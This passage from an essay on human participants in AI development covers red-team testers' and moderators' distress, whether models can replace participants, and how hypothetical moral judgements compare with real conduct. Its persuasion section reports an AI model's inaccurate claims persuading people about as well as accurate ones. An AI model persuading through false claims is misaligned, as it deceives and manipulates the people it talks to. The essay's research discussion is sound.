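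| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 of 23 | 11 of 11 |
| Stopped early or had wanted to | 12 of 23 | 1 of 11 |
| Average heart rate at rest | 70 | 78 |
| Average heart rate early in the test | 74 | 82 |
| Average heart rate late in the test | 78 | 79 |
| Median wait before a shock when she first fell silent near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

Six people therefore withdrew to spare a virtual woman, or to avoid watching her. Slater's group had run virtual-reality studies with hundreds of participants since the early 1990s, and no more than about five had ever withdrawn, all because of simulator sickness. Two participants in this study tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers as they read them out. Others said they could continue only by reminding themselves that nothing was really happening.

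Knowing that the victim is unreal clearly doesn't remove distress, but it is harder to say how much this knowledge reduces it. The participants reacted less intensely than Milgram's, but the virtual learner also protested less violently than Milgram's actor, which may account for the whole difference. Five of the 12 who wanted to stop knew Milgram's study well, which may have influenced them, though a statistical test found no significant effect.

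The text condition matters most for AI work, because testers often deal with a model through writing. The hidden learner never complained, so the experiment doesn't show that text is safe, and it can't separate the effect of seeing her from the effect of her protests. Slater and colleagues say they don't know what would have happened if she had protested in writing, as a chatbot easily could.

Knowing that there was no real victim may have protected participants in Slater and colleagues' study better from guilt than from stress. Those troubled by their own obedience could remind themselves that they had hurt no one, which Milgram's participants could not do while pressing the switches. This is a conjecture, since the researchers did not set out to measure guilt, and many of their participants were surprised by how they had responded.

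### Testers who play abusers and victims

Developers hire people to red-team their models, which means trying to provoke harmful replies before malicious users do. A tester might pose as a man who wants to stalk his former wife, or as a frightened teenager to see whether the model gives dangerous advice. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that this adds a risk that content moderators do not face, because testers help to create the disturbing material they see.

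Pendse and colleagues collected no new data from testers and draw their evidence mainly from other professions. Actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives. American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence each had seen. The comparison with acting is fairly close, but the one with killing is weak because a tester hurts nobody and knows it. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that people who red-teamed for Anthropic felt positively about the task.

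Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in mid-2023. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming, and many also moderated content or labelled data. One described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there, then bringing that language back to the team. Testers could feel worse about themselves as they got better at provoking a model. Yet nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare among everyone surveyed, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale.

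Nine testers are too few to estimate how common any problem is. Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through referrals and through technology companies that passed on the invitation. A company that circulates a survey about well-being may treat its workers better than one that doesn't, and the study did not include anyone who had already quit in distress. Four of the study's five authors worked at Microsoft Research, and one of them, Jina Suh, also co-wrote the paper by Pendse and colleagues, so the two works are not fully independent.

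Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured distress directly in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the capital's universities. Each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. One drew on their own experience of looking for tutoring work, asking the chatbot to imagine a parent interviewing a tutor from a regional university and later mocking him to a friend.

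Participants rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task. The average rise was large by the usual conventions, at 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less of their group, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. One said that when the AI spoke, it felt like "the whole world is speaking to me". The researchers recommended follow-up support to five of the 20, whose reactions included shame, a pounding heart, and a sense that their future might go badly.

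The study had no control group, so it is unclear how much of this distress the chatbot caused. Answering questions about stigma twice in an afternoon might also upset people. The researchers advertised on two Korean online forums and asked applicants about past hurt from the stereotype, so the results may not apply to testers with no personal connection to the subject they are testing. But the researchers also excluded the applicants who seemed most vulnerable, which makes five worrying reactions out of 20 harder to dismiss.

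A 45-minute session is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure. Studies of content moderators provide better evidence. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators by emailing international contractors linked to a large technology company. On standard questionnaires, 25.9% scored high enough for probable PTSD and 48.5% for probable depression. The researchers also studied 19 moderators around Seattle. Five met the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but trained clinical interviewers diagnosed it in only one of the 19.

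Surveys can therefore exaggerate how many people have a disorder, which is a reason for caution about the smaller surveys of testers. The Seattle moderators were still distressed, and the interviewers rated their PTSD symptoms as much more severe than those of 26 people who labelled data or did technology support. However, moderators do not role-play, and those in Seattle had all volunteered for a study that asked about mental health.

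For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, recruited through social media and then through participants' own contacts. They found that organisations marginalised vulnerable testers. More than half of the participants had under a year's experience and only two were women, so the study provides little evidence about long careers or about how women are treated across the industry.

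### People who write as companions

*I've Seen Enough* found that international moderators who had told fewer people about their jobs reported worse symptoms of depression. Among those who had experienced trauma, telling fewer people was also associated with worse symptoms of PTSD. The secrecy may have worsened their symptoms or resulted from them, and a Kenyan worker's testimony shows how each could reinforce the other.

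Asia (2025), in *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor*, describes working as a "chat moderator" in Nairobi. He wrote romantic and sexual messages to strangers under invented identities, and usually had three to five identities available at once. He might play a lesbian student in one window and a gay man in another, often taking over a conversation that another worker had begun. He earned $0.05 a message. The rules did not let him refuse or skip a conversation, however uncomfortable it made him. His non-disclosure agreement also kept him from explaining the job to his wife, who thought he was answering technical support requests.

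The platform sometimes checked that its workers were not bots. Once, Asia responded by insisting he was a real woman and describing "her" experiences, although he only had to show that he was human. He felt he was losing himself in the role.

Asia suspected that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or that its customers thought they were talking to one. The preface states more firmly that he trained and impersonated such companions, but he says the company never confirmed it. He also interviewed seven colleagues, one of whom said her service to her church had suffered. Asia brought this group of eight, including himself, together for a project that exists to publicise data workers' demands. Their accounts are good evidence that such harm happens, but they can't show how often.

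Asia's customers were real people who, as far as he knew, believed the people he invented were real too. Much of his guilt came from deceiving them, and a tester who lies to a chatbot has no such victim. If a developer hired two adults to improvise an intimate conversation and both knew it was fiction, that guilt would largely disappear. But they would still feel the strain of the role and discomfort at any sexual material they could not refuse.

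Low pay and missing benefits make these harms harder to recover from. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy organisation, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. Median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer, though others may have had it from elsewhere. A worker in this position can't easily turn down an upsetting task or pay for therapy afterwards.

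The executive summary does not explain how the two organisations found these workers, and a union's survey may attract people with complaints. The percentages may not hold for American data workers in general, and they do not show that the work made anyone ill.

### Which safeguards help

Kim and colleagues used most of the standard safeguards. They screened applicants with a questionnaire about trauma, excluded seven whose answers suggested they might be at risk, and gave those seven information about counselling. Five of the 20 who passed still reacted badly, so screening isn't enough on its own. It is also less reliable when people need the money enough to hide past trauma. One of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed suggested asking recruits what they are comfortable with and offering alternative assignments. If the alternative paid the same, recruits wouldn't lose money by answering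 honestly.

Participants in the Korean study could stop at any time and keep their full payment of $38, and one ended the task ten minutes early. Asia was paid by the message and could not skip a conversation. People who have the right to leave may still not use it. Slater and colleagues told everyone in advance that they could withdraw without giving reasons, but only six of the 12 who wanted to stop did so. When participants hesitated, the experimenter reminded them that they could stop but said that continuing was best for the experiment. It would be better to give participants a button that ends the session, and to keep anyone with an interest in the results from persuading them to stay.

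It is less clear how much limits on exposure help. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who spent more hours a week with harmful content slept somewhat worse. Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours of distressing content did not significantly predict PTSD or depression after accounting for other features of the workplace. Neither result establishes cause. Limits are still sensible because they are easy to impose and testers may not set their own. Of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants, 14 said that 45 minutes was too short. Developers can also reduce the strain of the role without reducing the hours. One tester in Zhang and colleagues' study liked working from a prepared list of prompts because someone else had invented them.

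Follow-up support only helps if people use it. All 67 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional support, but only 48 had used it, including five of the nine testers. One worker found the sessions a waste because the rules forbade discussing problems from outside work. Kim and colleagues offered contacts for free counselling for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress, though a week may be too short for some problems to appear. Volunteers and crowdworkers are in a weaker position. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that they get only the support organisers choose to provide.

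Pendse and colleagues also suggest methods that actors use to leave a role behind. A tester could use a separate username and a separate chat program for hostile work, then talk with colleagues about how it felt. They think non-disclosure agreements may not cover feelings, which would allow testers at different companies to support one another. An anxious worker is unlikely to rely on that interpretation, so the agreements should explicitly permit such conversations. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested them on testers. Pendse and colleagues' suggestion that organisations present the work as "bearing witness" to harm is more doubtful. It might comfort some people, but it could also lead a badly paid worker to think her distress shows a lack of commitment.

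Letting people leave without losing pay probably deserves priority among these safeguards in commercial work. It costs little, protects people whom screening has missed, and doesn't require anyone to predict who will be hurt.

### Whether the study needs people

Safeguards reduce distress but do not justify causing it. Many people would add that a benefit can't justify a risk if researchers could get the same benefit without it. If a model, an old dataset or a calmer exercise would answer the question equally well, there is no good reason to upset anyone. Researchers may therefore expose people to serious distress only when the study needs people in that setting. Even then, the study may be too dangerous, or too trivial to be worth the distress.

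A tester who likes her job might say that the risk is hers to take, just as adults are free to become firefighters. Most of the Korean participants wanted to go on longer, and some took pride in protecting people like themselves, which they would lose if software did the work. These are good reasons not to forbid the work, but they don't justify creating a risk that serves no purpose, particularly for workers who accept it only because they need the money. Since removing the task would take away these workers' pay, the developer should first try to make it safer.

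The question has become more pressing because some researchers propose replacing participants with language models. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) examined 16 such proposals, made up of 13 papers or technical reports and three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, and only six mentioned protecting participants. One proposal estimated that a model's answers cost about a thirtieth of what people charge on Mechanical Turk. The researchers started from prominent examples and followed citations, so these counts don't represent the whole field. Still, speed, scale and cost would give developers reasons to replace participants even if none were harmed.

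Whether a model can replace participants depends on what the participants were needed for. Suppose the developer of the mock ward wants to know how nurses would choose between replies A and B, which real nurses split 24 to 6. A model that always picks A will agree with 80% of the nurses. A model that picks A at random four times in five reproduces the split, but it will agree with a randomly chosen nurse only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The first model scores higher on the usual measure of accuracy, even though it never gives the minority's answer. A claim that a model matches human answers therefore means little unless the people making it specify whether they mean individual choices, averages or the spread of opinion.

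Researchers also have to check the model's answers against those of real people, so if the task is distressing, some participants must still go through it. The comparison will need repeating as models and opinions change. Using a model can therefore greatly reduce the number of people exposed but is unlikely to reduce it to zero. A model can't replace participants at all when their own reactions are the subject of the study. It might have predicted that 12 of Slater and colleagues' 23 participants would want to stop, but only those participants could show whether the prediction was right.

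Red-teaming is a harder case because its purpose is to find faults in a model, not to learn about people. Under the necessity argument, researchers should use software if it can find the same faults. Kim and colleagues reply that stereotypes are subtle and that the people they target recognise them best. They cite earlier research in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Their own participants drew on insults they had heard or feared, which is good evidence that experience guided the testing. But they did not run automated tests for comparison, so they can't show that software would have missed the faults their participants found.

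Agnew and colleagues' main objection would apply even to a model that predicted participants' answers perfectly. They argue that participation is meant to represent people's interests, give them some influence over what developers build, and let researchers learn from dealing with them. A model that predicted a nurse's answers would do none of this. The objection is strong when participants can affect the result, as in organised deliberation about what an AI system should do. It is much weaker for someone who wrote love letters at five cents each for a company whose purposes he had to guess, because he had no influence to lose and his complaint was closer to having been used than to having been left out.

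Replacing only some testers with software can also make the remaining jobs worse. *Locating Risk* (2025), a paper on people who review or produce sensitive content for AI, notes that as routine annotation becomes automated, companies give human workers more of the complex and disturbing tasks. Suppose 100 testers each read 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are disturbing. Software then takes over all the harmless outputs and half of the disturbing ones, and the company keeps ten testers for the rest. Total exposure falls from 5,000 disturbing outputs to 2,500, but each remaining tester now reads 250 instead of 50. A company that automates to protect people should therefore measure each tester's exposure as well as the total.

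Researchers who need people may still be able to choose who takes part and what they are exposed to. Slater and colleagues replaced the victim with a virtual character, although people may behave differently in virtual reality than elsewhere. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) replaced the ordinary participants in Milgram's experiment with 14 professional actors, who developed their characters with a director. Actors presumably have more practice at leaving a role behind, but the sample was small, and the researchers still withheld some information from the actors.

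In the mock ward, the developer mainly wants to know which patient an experienced nurse would treat first and why. It could learn most of this from written cases and calm rehearsals. A staged death is justified only if the assistant must learn how nurses decide under severe stress and the nurses taking part have separately agreed to it. Even then, the developer should first check whether real wards already have training recordings that would serve as well, and whether the nurses in them would consent to their use.

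## Whether judgements in simulations match real conduct

Written cases would spare the nurses a staged death, but the developer would then rely on hypothetical judgements, meaning judgements about cases that a person knows have no real consequences. Asking whether such judgements are reliable can mean three separate things: whether a nurse would give the same answer again, whether her answer predicts what she would do on a real ward, and whether it is a good judgement.

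### Three meanings of "reliable"

Suppose the developer gives the thirty nurses the same written cases in January and in March, watches them on real shifts, and asks senior clinicians to assess their decisions. A nurse could pass one of these tests and fail another.

| What the nurse does | Same answer twice? | Predicts her conduct? | Good judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says she would treat the sickest patient first, but on a busy shift treats whoever is shouting | Yes | No | Yes |
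| Dismisses women's vague symptoms both on paper and on the ward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads about two equally urgent patients and picks a different one each time | No | No | Yes, since either choice is defensible |

The nurse who gives in to shouting could help train an assistant that offers advice, but her answers would mislead a manager forecasting what happens on a busy night. The nurse who dismisses women's symptoms is more dangerous, because her answers are stable and match her conduct, and an assistant trained on them would overlook the same patients. Picking a different patient each time does no harm, because if the nurses choose each patient half the time, a reward model will correctly give the two choices equal rewards.

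Researchers test consistency by asking people the same question again after a delay. Cronbach's alpha requires only one session and reflects how closely people's answers to different questions correlate. A nurse might answer every question severely today because of her mood and leniently next month, so a high alpha doesn't establish that her answers will stay the same.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of research on moral judgement, describes an experiment in which people answered each moral dilemma twice, first with whatever came to mind and then after careful thought. In about 74% of cases they chose the option that would do the most good overall both times, and in 10% they rejected it both times, so roughly 84% of the answers stayed the same. This suggests that a little reflection seldom changes people's minds. But the second answer followed soon after the first,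 so the experiment doesn't show whether people would give the same answers months later.

Inconsistency also limits how well written answers can predict real decisions. A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means that they have a perfect one. As a rule, two measures can't correlate more strongly than the square root of the product of their consistencies. Suppose the nurses' written answers in January correlate at 0.8 with their answers in March, while one decision on a real shift correlates at only 0.2 with the next similar decision. The written answers then can't correlate above √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 with any single real decision, even if they reflect each nurse's general tendencies perfectly. The developer should therefore compare the written answers with each nurse's average over many real decisions, which is more stable than a single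 decision.

### A choice about mice

Psychologists often study moral judgement with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Diverting it is the utilitarian choice, because it does the least harm overall. Someone who refuses may take the deontological view that it can be wrong to harm an innocent person even for a good result.

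Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students in Belgium what looked like a real version of this choice. Each student entered a laboratory where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The experimenter said the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, though in fact no mouse received a shock.

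Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. When 83 other students read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would not press it. The students in the laboratory were therefore more willing to harm one mouse to spare five than those who only imagined the choice.

The students had also answered ten written dilemmas. Those who faced the cages had answered them one to two weeks earlier. Their answers were consistent with one another (alpha = 0.86). They predicted what students said about the imaginary mice but did not significantly predict what students did about the apparently real ones. However, students whose written answers were more utilitarian pressed the real button faster, doubted their choice less and felt less uncomfortable. The written dilemmas therefore seem to have measured something about how people experience such a decision.

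The experiment by Bostyn and colleagues is weaker evidence against hypothetical judgements than it first appears. A higher utilitarian score on the written dilemmas went with 2.14 times the odds of pressing the imaginary button and 1.35 times the odds of pressing the real one. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that the data for the real button were 5.6 times as likely if there was no link as under the alternative they specified. But a rough calculation from their figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real button, which includes the 2.14 found for the imaginary one. The written dilemmas may therefore have predicted real choices about as well as imaginary ones. Only about 31 students refused to press the real button, and each student made the choice once, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest link.

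The students who imagined the mice seem to have answered everything in one sitting, which would make their answers more alike. The paper does not mention random assignment to the two groups, though both came from the same student population.

*Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* offers a simpler explanation of the difference between 34% and 16%. People may weigh the same considerations in both settings but be readier to act when the situation is real. If so, and the change is similar for everyone, a developer could measure it on a few cases and correct for it, but no single correction would work if the change is much larger for some people than for others. The mouse experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because each student faced only one version of the choice.

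### Money against another person's pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, studied a more ordinary temptation. Each participant received £20. In each of 20 rounds, a stranger was due to get a painful electric shock, which the participant could cancel by paying £1 or weaken by paying less. Participants could keep whatever was left, and a random multiplier could raise it to as much as £200.

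The 20 participants who did this for apparently real stakes kept £12.52 of the £20 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description, said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less money when the choice was real.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked the question. The written version asked people whether they would spend their £20 to prevent all the shocks or keep the money, which gave someone who would have paid £10 to reduce the pain little way to say so. The real version let people compromise in every round. The average and spread of the written answers are exactly what would result if 24 people gave up all the money and two kept all of it.

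FeldmanHall and colleagues then made the imaginary version more detailed in stages, and people kept more at each stage. In the most detailed version, 15 people met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and the shocks were imaginary. The amount they kept did not differ significantly from that in the real version. If the amounts varied similarly in both groups, the researchers could have missed a difference of about £3 in either direction, which is much smaller than the original gap of £11.

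This result is encouraging for developers, because it suggests people can predict behaviour fairly well if they have enough detail and the same options. But it comes from comparing the averages of two different groups, which can match even if individuals would act quite differently from what they said. Matching averages could be enough for a developer who wants to know how nurses usually respond, but not for one who wants to identify the best nurses to learn from.

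### Moral dilemmas in virtual reality

Virtual reality can show people a dilemma in detail without falsely telling them that anyone will get hurt. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) used the footbridge version of the trolley problem, in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Some participants read the story and had ten seconds to answer each question about it. Others wore a headset, saw the trolley approach and heard the five people shout for help. They then had ten seconds to push the man with a joystick or do nothing. The researchers ran the experiment with psychology students and repeated it with members of the public.

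| | Read the story: pushing is acceptable | Read the story: would push | Wore the headset: pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Members of the public | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

The joystick does not seem to explain the difference. In a follow-up with 40 people, those who answered written dilemmas with a joystick gave much the same answers as those who used a keyboard. But a voice in the virtual scene told participants that they could save the five by pushing the man, but that the choice was theirs, and some may have taken this as a hint. The people who read the story also answered nine other dilemmas, whereas those with headsets faced only one.

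Participants who wore headsets knew that nobody would die, so the experiment compares two kinds of simulation and can't show which is closer to real conduct. Their heart rates rose by about five beats a minute during the virtual dilemma, and Slater's obedience study found that people can react strongly to a virtual victim. A faster heartbeat is evidence that someone takes a scene seriously, but it doesn't establish that they would push a real man.

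Earlier studies used dilemmas in which participants redirect a threat instead of pushing someone. According to Francis and colleagues, Patil's group found that people made utilitarian choices more often in virtual reality than on paper. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* adds that Patil's participants were more physically aroused by the virtual version. Navarrete's group, by contrast, found that most people made the utilitarian choice in both formats.

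These studies' findings on emotion also conflict. A well-known theory from the psychologist Joshua Greene attributes refusals to harm someone mainly to quick emotional reactions, and utilitarian choices to slower reasoning. Navarrete's results fit this theory, since more aroused participants made fewer utilitarian choices. But Patil's participants were more aroused and more utilitarian in virtual reality, and Francis and colleagues found no clear link between heart rate and choice. They suggest that seeing the five victims makes the result of doing nothing feel worse, which could outweigh people's reluctance to push. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

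### Where the experiments agree and clash

In the experiments with mice, money and the footbridge, people were more willing to harm one individual, or let one suffer, when the choice was real or vivid. But the students with the mice and the people on the virtual bridge harmed one to spare five, whereas FeldmanHall's participants let someone suffer for their own profit. So these results don't show that real or vivid choices make people either more selfish or more concerned with the general good.

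More realistic cases don't always give more accurate answers. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford point out that their group had compared real and imagined dilemmas before the mouse experiment. In one such study, *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, participants said whether someone should press a button, and the researchers varied whether that person was a player in a game show or a member of the audience. The person's role affected answers in opposite directions for an imagined train and an imagined game show. When the researchers staged the game show for real, the effect went in the same direction as for the train, so the far-fetched case matched the real one better than the realistic description did.

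In *What is the right question for moral psychology to answer?*, Bialek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) reject the view that hypothetical dilemmas reveal little about real decisions. On the available evidence, short written dilemmas seem to be a poor guide to how often people will do something, and nobody seems to have established how well they predict what a particular person will do. None of these experiments involved training an AI, and people can behave differently when they know they are training one.

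### Whether an AI should learn what people do

In FeldmanHall's research, nearly everyone wrote that they would give up money to keep a stranger from suffering, but when the choice was real, participants let a stranger suffer for money. Few people would want an AI system to learn to do the same, and the written answers are a better guide to how someone should treat a stranger. Researchers who compare judgement with conduct still often treat conduct as the standard.

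There are good reasons to prefer calm judgements in general. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* distinguishes between the "hot" state of someone making a decision and the "cold" state of someone thinking about it. It cites research in which people in a hot state took more risks and used information less well. A tired nurse may treat the loudest patient first because she can't stand the noise, but an assistant doesn't get tired and has no money at stake. If it copied her conduct, it would learn the effects of pressures it doesn't face.

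Being generous with imaginary money requires no sacrifice. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may answer hypothetical questions partly to look good, or may misjudge situations they have never experienced. A real situation also provides information that a written case omits. A nurse who sees a patient's grey skin may rightly treat patients in a different order from the one she would have chosen on paper. And anyone who thinks that sparing five mice matters more than sparing one should conclude that the students who faced the choice in the laboratory chose better than those who only imagined it.

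The developer therefore has to find out why a nurse's judgement and conduct differ. The assistant should learn from what she did if she changed her mind because she noticed a relevant symptom, but probably from what she said if she changed it because a relative was shouting at her. The developer could ask her which choice she stands by, but she might defend whichever one it attributed to her, as many of Wu's participants may have done when they didn't notice he had swapped their answers. It would be better to have experienced clinicians assess both choices without knowing which one she made on the ward.

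The right standard also depends on what the system is for. A system that forecasts how staff will cope during an emergency needs to learn what they do, including their mistakes. One that advises a nurse needs to learn from good judgements, but it should also predict which mistakes she is likely to make, so that it can remind her to check on a quiet patient she might overlook.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of such experiments, argues that data on how people would really act in an unavoidable crash could help to prepare human drivers and to design ethical algorithms for autonomous vehicles. The review treats these purposes together, but the case for preparing drivers is good, since it helps to know how they are likely to react, while the case for designing algorithms is weaker. A driver may have less than a second to react, whereas a manufacturer has months to decide what a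 car should do and can consult the people it might hit.

Developers should also word their questions carefully. In *Discrepancies between judgment and choice of action in moral dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) presented 240 people with 24 dilemmas and asked either whether an action was acceptable or whether they would do it. Participants' closeness to the potential victim influenced what they said they would do more than what they found acceptable. A nurse might say that she would treat her own brother first, even though she judges it wrong. A developer that asked only what she would do could teach an assistant to favour relatives.

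### What realism costs participants

Even if a developer has good reason to study conduct, realistic experiments can be hard to justify. Bostyn and colleagues used mice because human victims would have had to give informed consent, and a volunteer is no longer the innocent bystander that the dilemma requires. They then had to either shock the mice or deceive the students. They chose deception, and their department's ethics board approved the study in advance.

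The students rated their discomfort at 5.34 out of 7 on average, and 59 of them gave the maximum score. The researchers told students they could leave at any time with full course credit, and one did so after seeing the equipment. They also debriefed everyone immediately, which corrected the false belief about the shocks but couldn't undo the discomfort.

It is also unclear how convincing the deception was. During the debriefing, students rated how sure they had been that no shocks would follow, from 0% to 100%, and the average was 55%. Only 12 were completely certain, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the main results. Some students may also have overstated their earlier doubts, since the debriefing told them that the shocks were fake. Even so, the researchers caused considerable discomfort with a deception that students may have only partly believed.

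FeldmanHall and colleagues deceived participants more elaborately. The stranger was working with the researchers, and the video that seemed to show live shocks was a recording. The participants believed they had repeatedly let someone suffer for money, which is unpleasant to learn about oneself. Some might have refused to take part had they known the truth, which would make the deception harder to justify under the test of counterfactual consent.

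The most detailed imaginary version seems to have produced average behaviour similar to that in the deceptive version, without convincing anyone that they had hurt a person. A researcher who only wants to know how much people keep therefore has little reason to repeat the deceptive version, but might still need it to study guilt or to check whether the match holds in a larger sample.

When a dilemma involves serious harm, researchers generally can't make the stakes fully convincing without lying to participants or putting someone at risk. Virtual reality reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, because a scene realistic enough to change people's choices may also upset them.

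### Real money in an openly artificial task

When the stakes are small and financial, researchers can avoid the conflict by making them real. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which tested whether an AI system could persuade people to give to charity. The task was artificial, because participants joined a paid online study and typed messages to a stranger or a program. But at the end each received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children.

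Of 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 about donating and 1,019 talked to professional canvassers, whose company had raised money for the same charity. The remaining 341 discussed a neutral topic with an AI. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person relative to this last group, and the canvassers increased them by 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence came partly from more people donating and partly from larger donations.

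The bonuses cost only £2,888 in total, and nobody had to believe that a stranger was in pain. The participants gave informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI, so some may have been wrong about that. Real payment removes the need to lie about the stakes, though a study can still withhold other information.

A developer who measures only how an AI system changes people's opinions could easily misjudge what it can persuade them to do. Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured how far conversations changed people's political opinions in three related experiments, cite earlier work in which AI's effects on opinions and on actions were sometimes unrelated. In this case, the AI had a larger effect than the canvassers on both opinions and actions.

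The donation measure has limits. No separate group was asked how much they would hypothetically give, so the experiment can't show that real money led to more truthful answers. To test this, researchers could let half the participants make real donations and ask the other half to imagine doing so. People may also be unusually generous with a bonus they have just received, and giving away £1 is weak evidence about whether someone would pay £20 a month. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the stakes as low.

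A real donation can also be unreliable evidence, because it may not reflect a lasting change in what people are willing to give. About four and a half months later, participants who returned received a new £1 bonus and chose again. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

A donation also does not show that the donor judged well, because someone can give real money for a false reason. In the experiments on political opinions, the AI's inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as its accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling the two apart.

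A system trained on such data and rewarded for each extra penny would learn whatever gets people to pay, whether or not it is honest. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled by persuasiveness could help someone train a more persuasive model. Real stakes give better evidence of what people do, but they also make the data more useful to anyone who wants to manipulate people.

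### Checking the mock ward against real shifts

Using real money can give decisions about generosity real consequences, but it can't do the same for simulated triage. If the developer paid the nurses a bonus for every simulated patient they saved, it would add a motive they don't have on a real ward. The developer might still learn about their priorities by having each nurse divide a real £100 donation between equipment for a few critically ill patients and pain relief for many others. Her choice would have consequences, but the developer would learn little from it about how she acts when two alarms go off at once.

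To find out whether the nurses' written answers match their real conduct, the developer needs evidence from actual work. It could ask the nurses for permission to compare those answers with the decisions they later make for similar patients, using hospital records that don't identify the patients. The developer would also need the hospital's agreement and an independent review, and would have to keep the results from the nurses' managers. The comparison would need many cases because no two patients are alike. But it would measure real conduct without deceiving the nurses or adding to their stress.

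The developer could start with the written version, including the details and options that a nurse would have on the ward. If the written answers match the records for common problems such as chest pain, the developer has little reason to stage those problems with actors and alarms. It could then stage only the cases where the answers and the records differ, and ask clinicians to judge which of the two the assistant should follow.

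## How the training setting changes the judgements recorded

A nurse may answer cases differently for a developer than for anyone else, but comparing written answers with hospital records assumes that she answers them the same way. If she knows that an AI system will learn from her, she might follow the textbook and leave out the shortcuts she takes on a busy shift. Other features of the task, such as the page layout or how the developer pays her, can change her answers without her noticing.

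### Bargaining with an AI that learns

Psychologists use the ultimatum game to measure how much people will give up for fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get the proposed shares, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

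Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used this game to test whether people act differently when they believe an AI is learning from them. In the first of two online experiments, 213 people each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. Half the proposals were labelled as coming from an AI and half as coming from another participant. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair.

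The researchers told 110 of these people that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. A picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers, while the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. The difference for unfair offers was fairly small, about 0.36 standard deviations by a rough calculation from the published statistics.

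Self-interest could explain this result. Participants earned a bonus of 5% of their share in one randomly chosen round, and the rate would rise to 15% in the later session. Turning down $2 cost a participant ten cents at most. If the AI learned to offer $5 instead, the participant could gain an extra 45 cents in the later session.

The second experiment tested this explanation on 335 people by adding a group whose AI would face only other participants. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more than the control group did, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, which was a larger difference than in the first experiment. The trainers also rejected more of the $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair.

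People will give up money to make an AI treat strangers fairly, at least when the amounts are tiny. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis press release about the team's later work, puts the cost at "a few bucks". But in the 2023 experiments, rejecting the best unfair offer cost 15 cents, and only if the random draw picked that round. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and that participants may have hoped others would train a fair AI for them in return.

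### Persistence and replication

The same team reported the shift across five experiments in Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers also invited people to play again and told them that this time no AI would learn from their responses. Those who had trained an AI the first time still behaved the same way.

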